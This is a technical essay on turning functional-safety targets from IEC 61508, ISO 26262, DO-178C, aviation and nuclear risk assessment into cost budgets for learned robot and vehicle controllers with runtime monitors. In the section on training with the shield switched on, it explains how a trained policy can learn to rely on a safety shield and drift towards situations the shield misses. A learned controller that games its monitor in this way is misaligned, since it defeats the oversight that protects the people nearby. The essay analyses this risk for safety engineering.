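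A learned controller's mistakes are of this kind, and they need not involve a fault in the usual sense. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perception system that wrongly judges a road suitable for hands-off driving, so that drivers let go of the wheel when they still need to steer. The hardware and code may work as designed, while the trained model is not good enough at that judgement. The error will recur whenever the same conditions do, so for the purposes of the conversion it behaves like a systematic failure.

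The usual calculation of PFDavg leaves out such errors. In the pressure-protection example from The 61508 Association, the logic unit contributes only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ to a total of 1.29 × 10⁻³. That contribution comes from the failure rates of its input modules, processors and output modules, and includes nothing for the program that decides when to close the valves. Replacing that program with a trained policy on the same hardware would leave the calculated PFDavg unchanged, however bad the policy was.

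### What a SIL requires besides the number

Meeting the failure measure is only one of three requirements for a SIL. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a compendium for students at NTNU, describes the other two. Architectural constraints set how many hardware faults a design must tolerate, and systematic integrity requirements cover how people specify, build and test it. According to Lundteigen, the architectural constraints limit the damage if an engineer uses optimistic failure rates in the calculation.

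A sample data sheet in Reeve's talk shows how these requirements can conflict. It describes a position sensor with a PFDavg of 9.4 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. About 74% of the sensor's failures are either safe or detected by its own diagnostics. The sheet classes it as type B, the category for devices whose failure behaviour is not fully known, which usually includes anything that runs complex software. According to the table Lundteigen reproduces, a single type B device with that percentage can support only SIL 1. A designer who needs SIL 2 would have to install a second sensor, even though the PFDavg of one is already low enough.

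The sensor also has a systematic capability of SC 2. Systematic capability is a grade from SC 1 to SC 4 that expresses confidence, not a probability. SC 2 means that the precautions against systematic failure are good enough for SIL 2, provided that users follow the manufacturer's safety manual. Reeve lists three ways to justify such a grade:

- Route 1S: the developers followed a prescribed life cycle and used suitable techniques throughout.
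- Route 2S: the element has proved itself in use.
- Route 3S: software that already exists meets a separate set of requirements.

For Route 1S, the standard has tables that grade techniques by SIL. Running a policy through many episodes and counting its failures most resembles "statistical testing". In the validation table that Reeve reproduces, statistical testing has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and is "recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Functional testing and project management rank higher in the same table. Lundteigen explains that developers may replace a recommended technique with a comparable one without giving reasons. Evidence from a cost budget is therefore, at best, one optional item among many.

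A product's overall SIL is the lowest of its individual results. Lundteigen and Rausand call this the weakest-link principle in *Architectural Constraints*. In their example, a product with SIL 2 hardware and SIL 2 systematic integrity but SIL 1 software can claim only SIL 1.

Suppose a policy's expected cost corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. That rate alone does not qualify it for SIL 3, or even SIL 2. If the evidence about its development supports only SC 1, the function it performs can achieve SIL 1 at most, and if there is no such evidence, it can achieve no SIL at all. Adding copies of the policy would not help, because parallel elements can gain one grade of systematic capability only if they are independent, and identical policies would make the same mistakes at the same time.

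Route 1S is hard to follow for a trained policy. Lundteigen points out that an AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data, and that nobody can review its code as they would a conventional program's. In reinforcement learning, the reward, the cost function and the simulator take the place of the training data. A CMDP has a modest advantage because its cost function explicitly defines the events the designer wanted to avoid. An assessor could check that definition against the list of hazards, whatever the value of d.

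### Software in cars and aircraft

The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, makes the same division. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, the strictest. For ASIL D, it gives a target of less than 10⁻⁸ safety-goal violations per hour, counting only those caused by random hardware failures. For software, it recommends development and test methods according to the ASIL and sets no target failure rate.

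DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. The level determines how many development objectives a team must meet: 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. DO-178C states that developing software to a level does not imply a failure rate for it. A safety analyst therefore can't assign a level A program a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and add it to the rates for pumps and wiring.

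The budget for the 20-second landing controller came from the target for the whole failure condition. That target still applies to the aircraft. But under DO-178C, a low expected cost would not show that the controller's software had met its share of that target, because the analyst's calculation includes no failure rate for software.

### How a deterministic policy can have a failure rate

The best reply to the objection comes from research on software reliability, notably by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University London. They accept that a program with a fault fails every time it meets the conditions that trigger the fault, but nobody knows when those conditions will next arise. The failures therefore occur at unpredictable times, even though the fault produces them in a "systematic" way.

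Suppose a warehouse robot makes 60 aisle crossings an hour. Its policy always picks the same action in the same situation, and it always fails to stop for a person who is crouching behind a pallet of a certain height. If this happens at one crossing in 600 million, then

λ = crossings per hour × share of crossings that trigger the fault = 60 / (6 × 10⁸) = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The robot has a failure rate even though its policy is deterministic. Hardware is similar in that a crack in a valve grows according to physical laws, but engineers use a failure rate because they can't observe every crack. A policy that picks some actions at random, as the best policy in a CMDP sometimes must, can have a failure rate even in a single repeated situation.

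Engineers' own figures also do not fully separate random failures from systematic ones. Lundteigen notes that PFDavg and PFH cover systematic failures "to a certain extent". This makes sense where the failure rates come from operating plants, since a repair record may not show whether a valve stuck because it corroded or because someone chose the wrong valve.

The reply shows that a learned controller can have a failure rate. Finding that rate before the controller goes into service is harder, and Littlewood and Strigini were pessimistic about it. Ladkin reports that in 1993 they and another pair, Butler and Finelli, concluded by different statistical methods that testing could not feasibly establish a software failure rate below about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

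A short calculation shows why. Suppose an engineer knows nothing about λ and treats all values as equally likely. After t hours of testing without a failure, the probability that the software will run for another s hours without one is

P = t / (t + s)

After a year without failure, there is an even chance of another. But the chance of reaching 10⁷ hours without failure, the average time between failures at 10⁻⁷ per hour, is less than one in a thousand. Ladkin summarises Littlewood and Strigini as arguing that an engineer who wants tests to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour or better must already have a very good reason to believe it, and he asks why anyone with such a reason would bother with the tests.

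The reason would have to come from the way the software was developed, and that is a problem for the objectors too. Ladkin says that nobody has shown a link between a particular development technique and a particular level of software quality, let alone across the whole range of SILs. Typical safety-critical code has about one error per thousand lines, and the best result he cites is one per 25,000. Any of those errors might be dangerous, so a conventional program that satisfies every table for SIL 3 may not have a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour either. This is a serious criticism of the standard, but it doesn't show that a trained policy is safe.

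Testing many copies at once makes low failure rates less impractical to demonstrate. Ladkin considers running 4,000 copies of a programmable chip for three months, for a total of roughly ten million hours. To support a claim of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with 98% confidence, 4,000 robots would have to run for a little over 13 months without such a failure.

Simulation could be faster still. The same claim needs about 7 billion episodes of 1,000 steps, which a simulator running a million steps a second would finish in 81 days. This is an advantage over the software of 1993, but the test would measure the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulator's designers never thought of people crouching behind pallets, the robot could pass every episode without ever being tested on them.

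### If the policy changes

All these calculations assume the policy stays the same, but many teams want to retrain it as new data come in. If the fleet of 4,000 robots gets a new policy every month, each version has about 2.9 million hours of use. Even with no failures, that supports a claim of only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 98% confidence, which is in the SIL 1 band. To support a claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour for each monthly version, the fleet would need about 54,000 robots.

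Ordinary equipment also has this problem. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida that a hardware device needs 30 million hours of use, across at least ten applications, before its record is good enough to count. She warns that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the record.

For a deterministic policy, engineers can work out how much of the old evidence applies to the new policy. The new policy has the same failures as the old one as long as it takes the same actions, so its failure rate can exceed the old one by at most the rate at which the two policies first act differently in an episode. Engineers may be able to show that a small repair to a conventional program changes its behaviour only in one rare case. But a retrained policy will probably act differently many times an hour, and a team that saw no difference in 10 million hours would have had little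 reason to retrain. The bound is therefore almost useless for a retrained policy, which needs new evidence.

The problem is worse for a policy that keeps learning during operation, because it may never stay the same long enough for anyone to measure its failure rate. A cost budget can still guide its training, but past compliance gives little assurance that the policy will comply after its next update.

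### If the environment changes

Even a frozen policy has different failure rates in different environments. If the warehouse starts using pallets of the dangerous height ten times as often, the robot's failure rate may rise from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour without any change to the robot. Valve failure rates also depend on the environment, which is why Lundteigen says failure data must come from similar devices in similar environments.

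Similar conditions are much harder to define for a learned controller, though. An engineer knows that heat and corrosive fluids affect a valve, but pallet height affects the robot only because of a flaw that nobody has found. Staff may also step in front of the robot more often once they learn that it nearly always stops, and the old failure rate could then be too low.

A stable environment is therefore a reasonable assumption for a fenced machine that handles one product, but a doubtful one for a robot among people. Choosing episodes for training and testing raises the same problem in more detail.

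### If failures come in clusters

Clustered failures leave the conversion from λ to d unchanged, but they weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose the 4,000 robots all have the same policy, and a supplier introduces a jacket whose wearer the policy does not recognise as a person. Many robots may then fail in the same week, and the fleet's millions of earlier hours would not have tested the policy on that jacket.

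If failures come in clusters of 50 on average, a robot fleet with 10⁻⁷ failures per hour has 2 × 10⁻⁹ clusters per hour. Long periods without failure are then much more likely, so the testing needed for 98% confidence grows by a factor of 50, from 13 months to about 56 years for 4,000 robots.

A learned controller's actions also partly determine which situations it meets. Training moves the policy towards whatever earns reward, including situations where the cost function misses a hazard, whereas a programmer gains nothing from where a mistake falls. If the simulator does not count a collision with a person's foot, and driving close to people saves time, the policy will tend to drive close to people. Its flaws will then come up far more often than if it met situations by chance.

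These difficulties do not restore Reeve's claim that systematic failures can't be quantified. A frozen policy in a closed, well-known setting can have a failure rate that testing can estimate, at least at levels around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per hour. But the difficulties all get worse as the target gets stricter, and the conversion most needs support for targets in the SIL 3 band.

### Standards for AI

None of the AI standards considered here assigns failure rates to trained models in its published scope or in committee summaries.

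IEC 61508 offers little help. Lundteigen, in a compendium revised in July 2026, still treats the 2010 edition as current and says that it does not permit AI. The standard's wording is narrower. Its table of software-architecture techniques marks AI used for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A third edition has been in development for years, but the 2010 text applies until that edition is published.

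ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is more permissive about AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. But it is a Technical Report, which provides information and sets no requirements. It describes properties and risk factors of AI systems, along with methods and processes for dealing with them.

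Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. The first sets requirements, and ISO/IEC registered it as a project in May 2024. The second gives guidance and covers the same three uses of AI, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The third contains examples. It was still a committee draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC had just closed the comment period. A limited search found no sign that ISO/IEC had published any part by early October 2026.

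The aviation industry has gone further in explaining how a trained model fits into the existing division. The engineering body SAE International and its European counterpart for aviation equipment, EUROCAE, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. Their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains that existing standards call for engineers to trace source code back to functional requirements, which they can't do for a design that a machine has produced from data.

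The draft treats a deployed model as software, which is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", and attributes random failures only to the hardware that supports it. This extends the DO-178C position to machine learning, so a converted cost budget cannot serve as a software failure rate.

It would not cover most of the controllers discussed here in any case. The first issue is limited to models trained offline by supervised learning (from labelled examples) and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C, so it excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic, which have a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026, but a EUROCAE listing gave the end of December 2026. The same limited search found no announcement of its publication.

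Still, the presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A team that follows the standard will therefore have to decide how many errors a model may make in testing. A failure-rate target could help the team set that limit, even though passing the test would not give the model a failure rate to use in a safety calculation.

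## The case for setting the target on the whole system and giving the controller a share

The direct conversion gives a learned controller the entire failure-rate target. Many safety engineers would question this, because the target applies to the whole machine, which usually has other safeguards against accidents, such as a monitor that stops a robot when it gets too close to a person. On this view, the engineer first works out how much those safeguards cover and then derives the controller's cost budget from what is left.

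### How aviation arrived at 10⁻⁹

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition is already a share of a larger figure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the United States Federal Aviation Administration, traces the limit to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that hazards from the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that all such hazards together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

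To check that total, an analyst would have to add up every hazard on the aircraft, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal part:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

These inputs are rough. *AMJ 25.1309*, the older European guidance, says the figure of about 100 conditions was "arbitrarily" assumed. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade-press article, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that rate is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the article presents 10⁻⁷ as an improvement on it.

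An engineer who gives a learned policy the full 10⁻⁹ is therefore giving it 1% of the failure rate allowed for all the aircraft's systems together. That could be right if only the policy can cause the failure condition. But a sensor, an actuator or a power supply can also make a landing go wrong, and each needs part of the same 10⁻⁹. If the policy gets a tenth, its limit is 10⁻¹⁰.

The guidance also changes the budget for a controller that handles only the last 20 seconds of a landing. Multiplying the hourly target by an average flight time of two hours gave that controller 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. The FAA rejects averaging the risk over flight time for a failure condition that arises only in certain phases, and applies the limit per flight instead. The allowance is then 10⁻⁹ per landing, however long the flight is. This is still 180 times the allowance from converting the hourly target directly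 to 20 seconds.

Meeting the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is not enough for certification. The target was designed for aircraft that already have a second line of defence, and the FAA does not treat it as a goal for accident rates. The FAA also does not accept a design in which a single failure leads to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The main exception to this rule is a failure that any experienced person would agree would not happen, and applicants may not use probabilities to argue for it. On a cautious reading, a policy that could crash the aircraft with one wrong action would break the rule even if the probability of that action were 10⁻¹² per flight hour.

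### Unsafe actions as demands

For a protection function with a low demand rate, the hazard rate is the demand rate multiplied by PFDavg. If the function protects people from a learned controller, each demand is an unsafe action by the controller, one that would lead to a hazardous event if nothing intervened. A limit on the hazard rate therefore limits how often the controller may act unsafely.

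Suppose a warehouse robot takes one unsafe action every 10 hours, and its monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of them:

0.1 per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ hazardous events per hour

This is 1,000 times a target of 10⁻⁷. To meet the target with the same controller, the monitor could miss only one unsafe action in a million, which is ten times better than the best PFDavg in the SIL 4 band. With the same monitor, the controller could take only one unsafe action every 10,000 hours. In general,

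permitted unsafe actions per hour = target hazard rate / monitor's miss probability

For a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, this gives:

| Monitor's miss probability | Permitted unsafe actions per hour | Average time between them | Cost budget per 20-second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no monitor) | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
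| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 hours | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The cost function has to match the budget. The budgets in the table apply if the policy incurs a cost of 1 whenever it chooses an unsafe action, whether or not the monitor stops it. If the policy incurs a cost only when someone is in danger despite the monitor, the budget is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in every row.

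Aviation gives similar credit for rare demands. In the FAA's example, a single system protects a cargo hold against fire. An uncontrolled fire could destroy the aircraft, but the system's failure matters only if there is a fire. A failure that disables the system therefore needs to meet only the criteria for a "major" failure condition, which allow about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

Dividing the target also seems to make it much easier to test. Unsafe actions harm nobody if the monitor stops them, so a team can count them in ordinary operation. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ unsafe actions per hour with 98% confidence would take about 39,000 robot-hours without an unsafe action. A fleet of 4,000 robots would need about 10 hours, though it would be sensible to spread the test over many days and sites. Testing the monitor's miss probability of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,900 staged unsafe actions without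 a miss. Testing the whole target directly would take the same fleet a little over 13 months.

If the monitor misses 1 in 10 unsafe actions, the controller may take only 10⁻⁶ of them per hour, which is at the strict end of the SIL 1 band. Engineers who apply IEC 61508 generally do not accept a claim below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system. To claim a lower rate, they have to develop the control system as a safety-related system and meet the SIL's other requirements. That is hard for a trained policy, so it makes sense to pair the policy with a monitor that misses no more than 1 in 100 unsafe actions. The monitor then needs the SIL, but it can be a much simpler program that compares a distance with a threshold.

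### When the monitor is broken

So far we have considered a working monitor that misses an unsafe action because of its design. For example, it may be unable to see someone behind a pallet. The monitor's hardware can also develop a hidden failure, such as a stuck relay.

Hidden failures in the monitor respond differently to changes in the controller. Suppose they occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and the robot takes an unsafe action every 10 hours. A hazardous event then follows about 10 hours after each failure, so hazardous events also occur at about 10⁻⁶ per hour. If further training halves the number of unsafe actions, the delay grows to about 20 hours, but the rate hardly changes. At this demand rate, the hazardous event rate depends mainly on the monitor's own PFH.

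The controller starts to matter once unsafe actions are rare enough for a test to find the fault first. If hidden failures occur at a rate λₘ, unsafe actions at a rate D, and technicians test the monitor every τ hours, the rate of hazardous events from hidden failures is

λₘ × [1 − (1 − exp(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)]

This assumes that technicians repair the monitor after the first event. The expression in square brackets is the probability that an unsafe action occurs before the next test. It approaches 1 when unsafe actions are frequent and is about Dτ/2 when they are rare, in which case the full formula reduces to D × PFDavg.

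At one unsafe action per 10,000 hours, with yearly tests and the same monitor, hidden failures cause 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour. That is over three times the target of 10⁻⁷, even without counting misses by a working monitor. Monthly tests reduce the rate from hidden failures to 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. Hidden failures and misses together then slightly exceed the target, so the controller has to improve to about one unsafe action per 14,000 hours.

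### Causes that defeat both

Omron notes that multiplying the demand rate by PFDavg gives the hazard rate only if the protection system is sufficiently independent of the equipment and its control system. If one cause can both make the controller act unsafely and disable the monitor, the hazard rate is higher than the product.

Engineers usually estimate such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction β of a component's failures also disable its partner. In the pressure-protection example from The 61508 Association, β was 10% for a pair of identical valves. For a controller and its monitor, β can stand for the fraction of unsafe actions whose cause also makes the monitor miss them. If m is the miss probability for all other unsafe actions, then

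hazard rate = D × [β + (1 − β)m]

With one unsafe action per 10,000 hours and m = 10⁻³ again, a β of only 1% gives a hazard rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 11 times the target. To meet the target, the controller would have to improve to one unsafe action per 110,000 hours. If β is 10%, as for the valves, the monitor reduces the hazard rate by a factor of only about 10. Reducing m further would hardly help, since almost all the remaining risk comes from β.

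This undermines the easy test, because the team can use staged unsafe actions to measure m but not β. The team causes those actions itself, so they don't share the causes that make the policy act unsafely in operation. To show that the monitor catches the policy's own mistakes, the team would have to wait for the policy to make them. At one unsafe action every 10,000 hours, collecting 3,900 would take 39 million hours, the same time as a direct test of the 10⁻⁷ target, so the easy test saves time only by assuming independence.

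Shared sensors are the most obvious threat to that assumption. If the policy does not recognise a person in an unfamiliar jacket, a monitor that uses the same camera and a network trained on the same images may not either. A monitor that stops the robot when a simple laser scanner detects anything within 2 metres would probably still work.

The FAA's examples of common causes include shared sensors, errors in requirements and design, and an intermittent short circuit in the path of the monitored signal, which can defeat the monitor. If an applicant can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure. The rule against catastrophic single failures might then apply to a policy and a monitor that share a camera, in which case no value of β would be low enough.

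The car industry's ISO 26262 has a similar condition for dividing safety requirements, a practice called ASIL decomposition. Engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between two elements, for instance with ASIL B for each, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. They may also give the whole of ASIL D to one element and develop the other under ordinary quality management, which would suit a learned controller with a conventional monitor. Decomposition concerns how strictly engineers develop each element, and the target for random hardware failures still applies to the whole function.

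Dependence can also arise inside the software. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a runtime shield for robots whose friction, mass and other physical properties change between episodes. When the robot is close to an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would take the robot. It allows a margin for prediction error and picks one of the safest actions. If none passes the safety check, it picks the one with the best safety score.

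The policy and the shield rely on the same learned estimate of the robot's physics. If the estimated friction is too high, the policy may brake too late while the shield predicts that the robot will stop in time. The margin is a partial defence because it grows when recent predictions have been wrong, but it can't respond to an error until that error has produced a wrong prediction. Kwon and colleagues do not claim that the policy and the shield are independent, and they don't need to, because their theoretical limit on unsafe steps applies to the two together.

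However, the limit is far too loose for a SIL. If a safe action is always available, the average share of unsafe steps is at most the error probability chosen for the predictions, which was 2% in the experiments. A controller that acts 50 times a second could therefore take one unsafe step every second on average.

Calculations that leave out common causes can make a system look more reliable than it is. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that uncritical analysis can produce "highly unrealistic figures". Their method, widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, therefore includes common-cause and systematic failures. They use the results mainly to compare designs, since the true reliability remains uncertain. It is sensible to use β for a learned controller in the same way, because learned controllers lack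 the decades of repair records that exist for valves.

### Training with the shield switched on

A team has to decide whether the shield is active while the policy trains. If it is, and the policy incurs a cost only for hazardous events, training does little to discourage unsafe actions that the shield stops.

Suppose the simulated shield misses 1 unsafe action in 1,000. A budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ hazardous events per episode then permits 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ unsafe actions per episode, the same as in the table. That limit is correct as long as the real shield is equally good. If the real shield misses 1 in 100, the robot will cause hazardous events at ten times its target rate.

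A simulated shield that never misses is worse, because the cost is zero whatever the policy does. If the warehouse robot loses no more time when the shield brakes than when the policy slows down, it may learn to approach every aisle crossing at full speed. If it makes 60 crossings an hour, someone is in the way each time, and the real shield misses 1 time in 1,000, this would cause 0.06 hazardous events per hour, 600,000 times the target.

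Training may also increase the fraction of unsafe actions that the shield misses. An intervention usually slows the robot down, so risky actions earn more reward when the shield doesn't detect them. If the cost function relies on the same sensor as the shield, it won't detect them either. The policy will then drift towards situations where the shield fails, and a miss probability measured on staged unsafe actions will be too low.

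Training without the shield avoids these incentives, but the shield's interventions may later put the robot in positions that did not occur in training. A reasonable compromise is to keep the shield active during training but count each unsafe action the policy proposes against its budget, even if the shield replaces that action. The policy then learns to work with the shield, and the budget still limits the demand rate.

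Kwon and colleagues assign cost according to the state the robot actually reaches, so an action that the shield replaces incurs no cost unless the replacement is also unsafe. However, they add a term to the training objective that pushes the policy away from actions with high expected cost. In simulated tasks with two kinds of robot, the shield and this term together generally gave a better balance of reward and safety than either alone. Their main results do not include a test of shield-trained policies without the shield, so they do not show how much the policies came to depend on it.

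The experiments also show why the demand rate is hard to estimate from a shield's log. The shield triggered between 7% and 29% of the time, depending on the robot and the task. But a trigger meant only that the robot was close enough to danger for the shield to run its full check, and many of the policy's actions at those moments may have been safe. To estimate the demand rate, a team would have to record the action the policy would have taken without the shield and check whether it would have been unsafe.

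### Demands that come from traffic

In the warehouse example, the controller's own mistakes create the demands, but on a road other drivers create many of them. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated how reliable a self-driving car's perception and safety monitor must be when such hazards arise regularly. They took one severe accident per 100,000 hours of driving as the limit, to match a human driver.

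The estimate of the number of hazards comes from drone recordings of German motorways, using cars travelling at 100 to 130 km/h. A hazard was any moment when two cars would collide within 5 seconds if the front one slowed and the rear one sped up. By this definition there were 197.4 hazards an hour, or about one every 18 seconds, and a hazard lasted about 4 seconds on average.

In Popov and colleagues' model, the car either detects a hazard at once or misses it. A missed hazard can disappear by itself, lead to an accident, or be detected late, and a late response may still end in an accident. They calculated the probability of at least one accident in 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving.

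If perception overlooked 1 hazard in 10,000 and everything else worked perfectly, the probability of an accident was almost 2%, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour. At 1 in 2,000 it was about 8%, just within the limit of 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour. At that level, the car overlooks a hazard about once every 10 hours, so perception can fail about 10,000 times as often as the car is allowed to crash. Popov and colleagues conclude that a component's failure rate does not have to be as low as the accident target. Overlooking only 1 hazard in 2,000 is still demanding, because by their figures good machine-learning systems detect only 80% to 99% of objects.

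Most of the factor of 10,000 comes from the assumption that only about 1 overlooked hazard in 9,000 leads to an accident. Popov and colleagues could not estimate this figure from their data and instead varied the underlying probabilities within narrow ranges. If 1 in 100 led to an accident, perception could overlook only about 1 hazard in 200,000. The model also assigns the accident probability to each overlooked hazard regardless of how long the car overlooks it, so it is unsurprising that the duration made almost no difference to their results.

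The safety monitor has a much stricter requirement. When it failed in one correctly perceived hazard in a million, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours was above 80%. To stay within 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, it may fail in only about 1 hazard in 20 million:

10⁻⁵ / 197.4 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

The difference arises because every monitor failure in this model is an accident, whereas nearly all overlooked hazards cause no harm. The monitor therefore has to be as reliable per hour as the whole car. Components can be less reliable than the system only if enough of their failures are harmless.

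Popov and colleagues assume that a self-driving car would meet as many hazards as human drivers do. A learned policy could meet fewer by keeping a larger distance from the car in front. If it halved the number of hazards and nothing else changed, the accident rate would also halve. A cost of 1 for each new hazard would limit the demand rate, just as a cost for each unsafe action does in the warehouse. But other drivers can still cut in, so the budget can't be lower than the number of hazards no policy could avoid.

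### Passing requirements to the learned component

AMLAS-RL is a method for making this kind of allocation for reinforcement learning. It adapts AMLAS, an existing method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS-RL. In the first two, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component, then translate them into a form the training team can use. The other four cover data, training, verification and deployment.

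In Imrie and colleagues' example, a simulated delivery vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and have at most a 0.1 probability of hitting an obstacle. All three limits apply to a single mission, and Imrie and colleagues do not derive them from an hourly or per-demand target.

They pass the limits to the controller unchanged because it has complete control of the vehicle. They expect less overlap between system and component requirements where the component controls only part of the system, such as a car's steering, but they don't give a formula for a smaller share. If the vehicle had an independent shield, the demand-rate formula could be used to calculate that share. With a system limit of 0.001 collisions per mission and a shield that missed 1 in 100 demands, the controller's limit would again be 0.1 demands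 per mission.

The example also shows how an allocation can lose part of a requirement. The limit of 20 time steps applies to every mission, because longer exposure could damage the goods. But Imrie and colleagues count the requirement as met because the vehicle averaged 15.94 steps in unsafe zones across 1,000 test missions. Many of those missions could still have exceeded 20 steps, as missions can under an ordinary cost budget.

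The vehicle later failed a separate test in which it started close to the obstacle. Its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, and it reached the goal in only 57.6% of missions. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage to re-evaluate the training and test plans.

They mention a shield only as a possible remedy if problems appear during deployment. Adding one then would change the first-stage allocation. The controller could have a looser collision limit, but the shield would need its own requirement, and the team would have to check how often the shield fails in the same situations as the policy.

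## The case for a separate limit for each kind of initiating event

Engineers can divide a target among the events that start accidents, as well as among components. Nuclear engineers already calculate risk this way, and they define an initiating event as a disturbance, such as a burst pipe, that leads to an accident unless safeguards work. On this view, a learned controller needs a separate cost budget for each kind of initiating event, because a single average can hide a poor response to the most frequent ones.

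### How an event tree works

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a plant will have an accident and which sequences of events could lead to one. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which covers a Westinghouse reactor, lists the steps. Analysts identify the initiating events and draw an event tree for each. They find how likely each safeguard is to fail by using fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. After allowing for common-cause failures and human errors, they calculate the core-damage frequency.

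Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 25 years. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still gives off heat and the main cooling pumps need power. The event tree branches at each safeguard:

1. Emergency diesel generators should start and supply the pumps. They fail with a probability of 0.002.
2. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam should cool the core, with batteries running its controls. It fails with a probability of 0.05.
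3. If that pump works, staff have until the batteries run out to restore power. They fail to do so with a probability of 0.1.

| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Power restored in time | End state | Probability, given the loss of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.998 |
| Fail | Works | Yes | Safe | 0.00171 |
| Fail | Works | No | Core damage | 0.00019 |
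| Fail | Fails | Too late | Core damage | 0.0001 |

The probabilities of the two core-damage paths add up to 0.00029. This is the conditional core-damage probability, the chance of core damage once the grid connection is lost. Multiplying it by 0.04 grid losses a year gives 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents a year, or about one every 86,000 years.

For real plants, the frequencies come partly from operating records. *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Gentillon and colleagues, 2005) uses records of grid losses from 1986 to 2004 to analyse station blackouts at American plants.

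If event i happens fᵢ times a year and leads to core damage with probability pᵢ, then

core-damage frequency = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

with the sum running over all initiating events. The earlier rule for a protection function, demand rate times PFDavg, is the case with one event and one safeguard.

### What the core-damage goal stands for

Core damage does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, because the containment building may hold in the radioactive material. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore starts from the risk to people nearby. Its 1986 policy statement says that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to these people's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and that operating the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from other causes. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang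 and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the usual numerical versions as 5 × 10⁻⁷ prompt deaths and 2 × 10⁻⁶ cancer deaths per person per year.

Calculating deaths requires modeling weather, population and evacuation, so most assessments stop before that step. EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, explains that the NRC adopted two surrogates. A core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year stands in for the cancer objective, and a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year for large early releases of radioactive material for the prompt-death objective.

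The first surrogate works if core damage gives a typical person near the plant no more than a 2% chance of dying of cancer, since 10⁻⁴ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The second allows a 5% chance of prompt death after a large early release. EPRI says the surrogates include some margin, but a reactor whose accidents had much worse consequences could meet both and still miss the health objectives.

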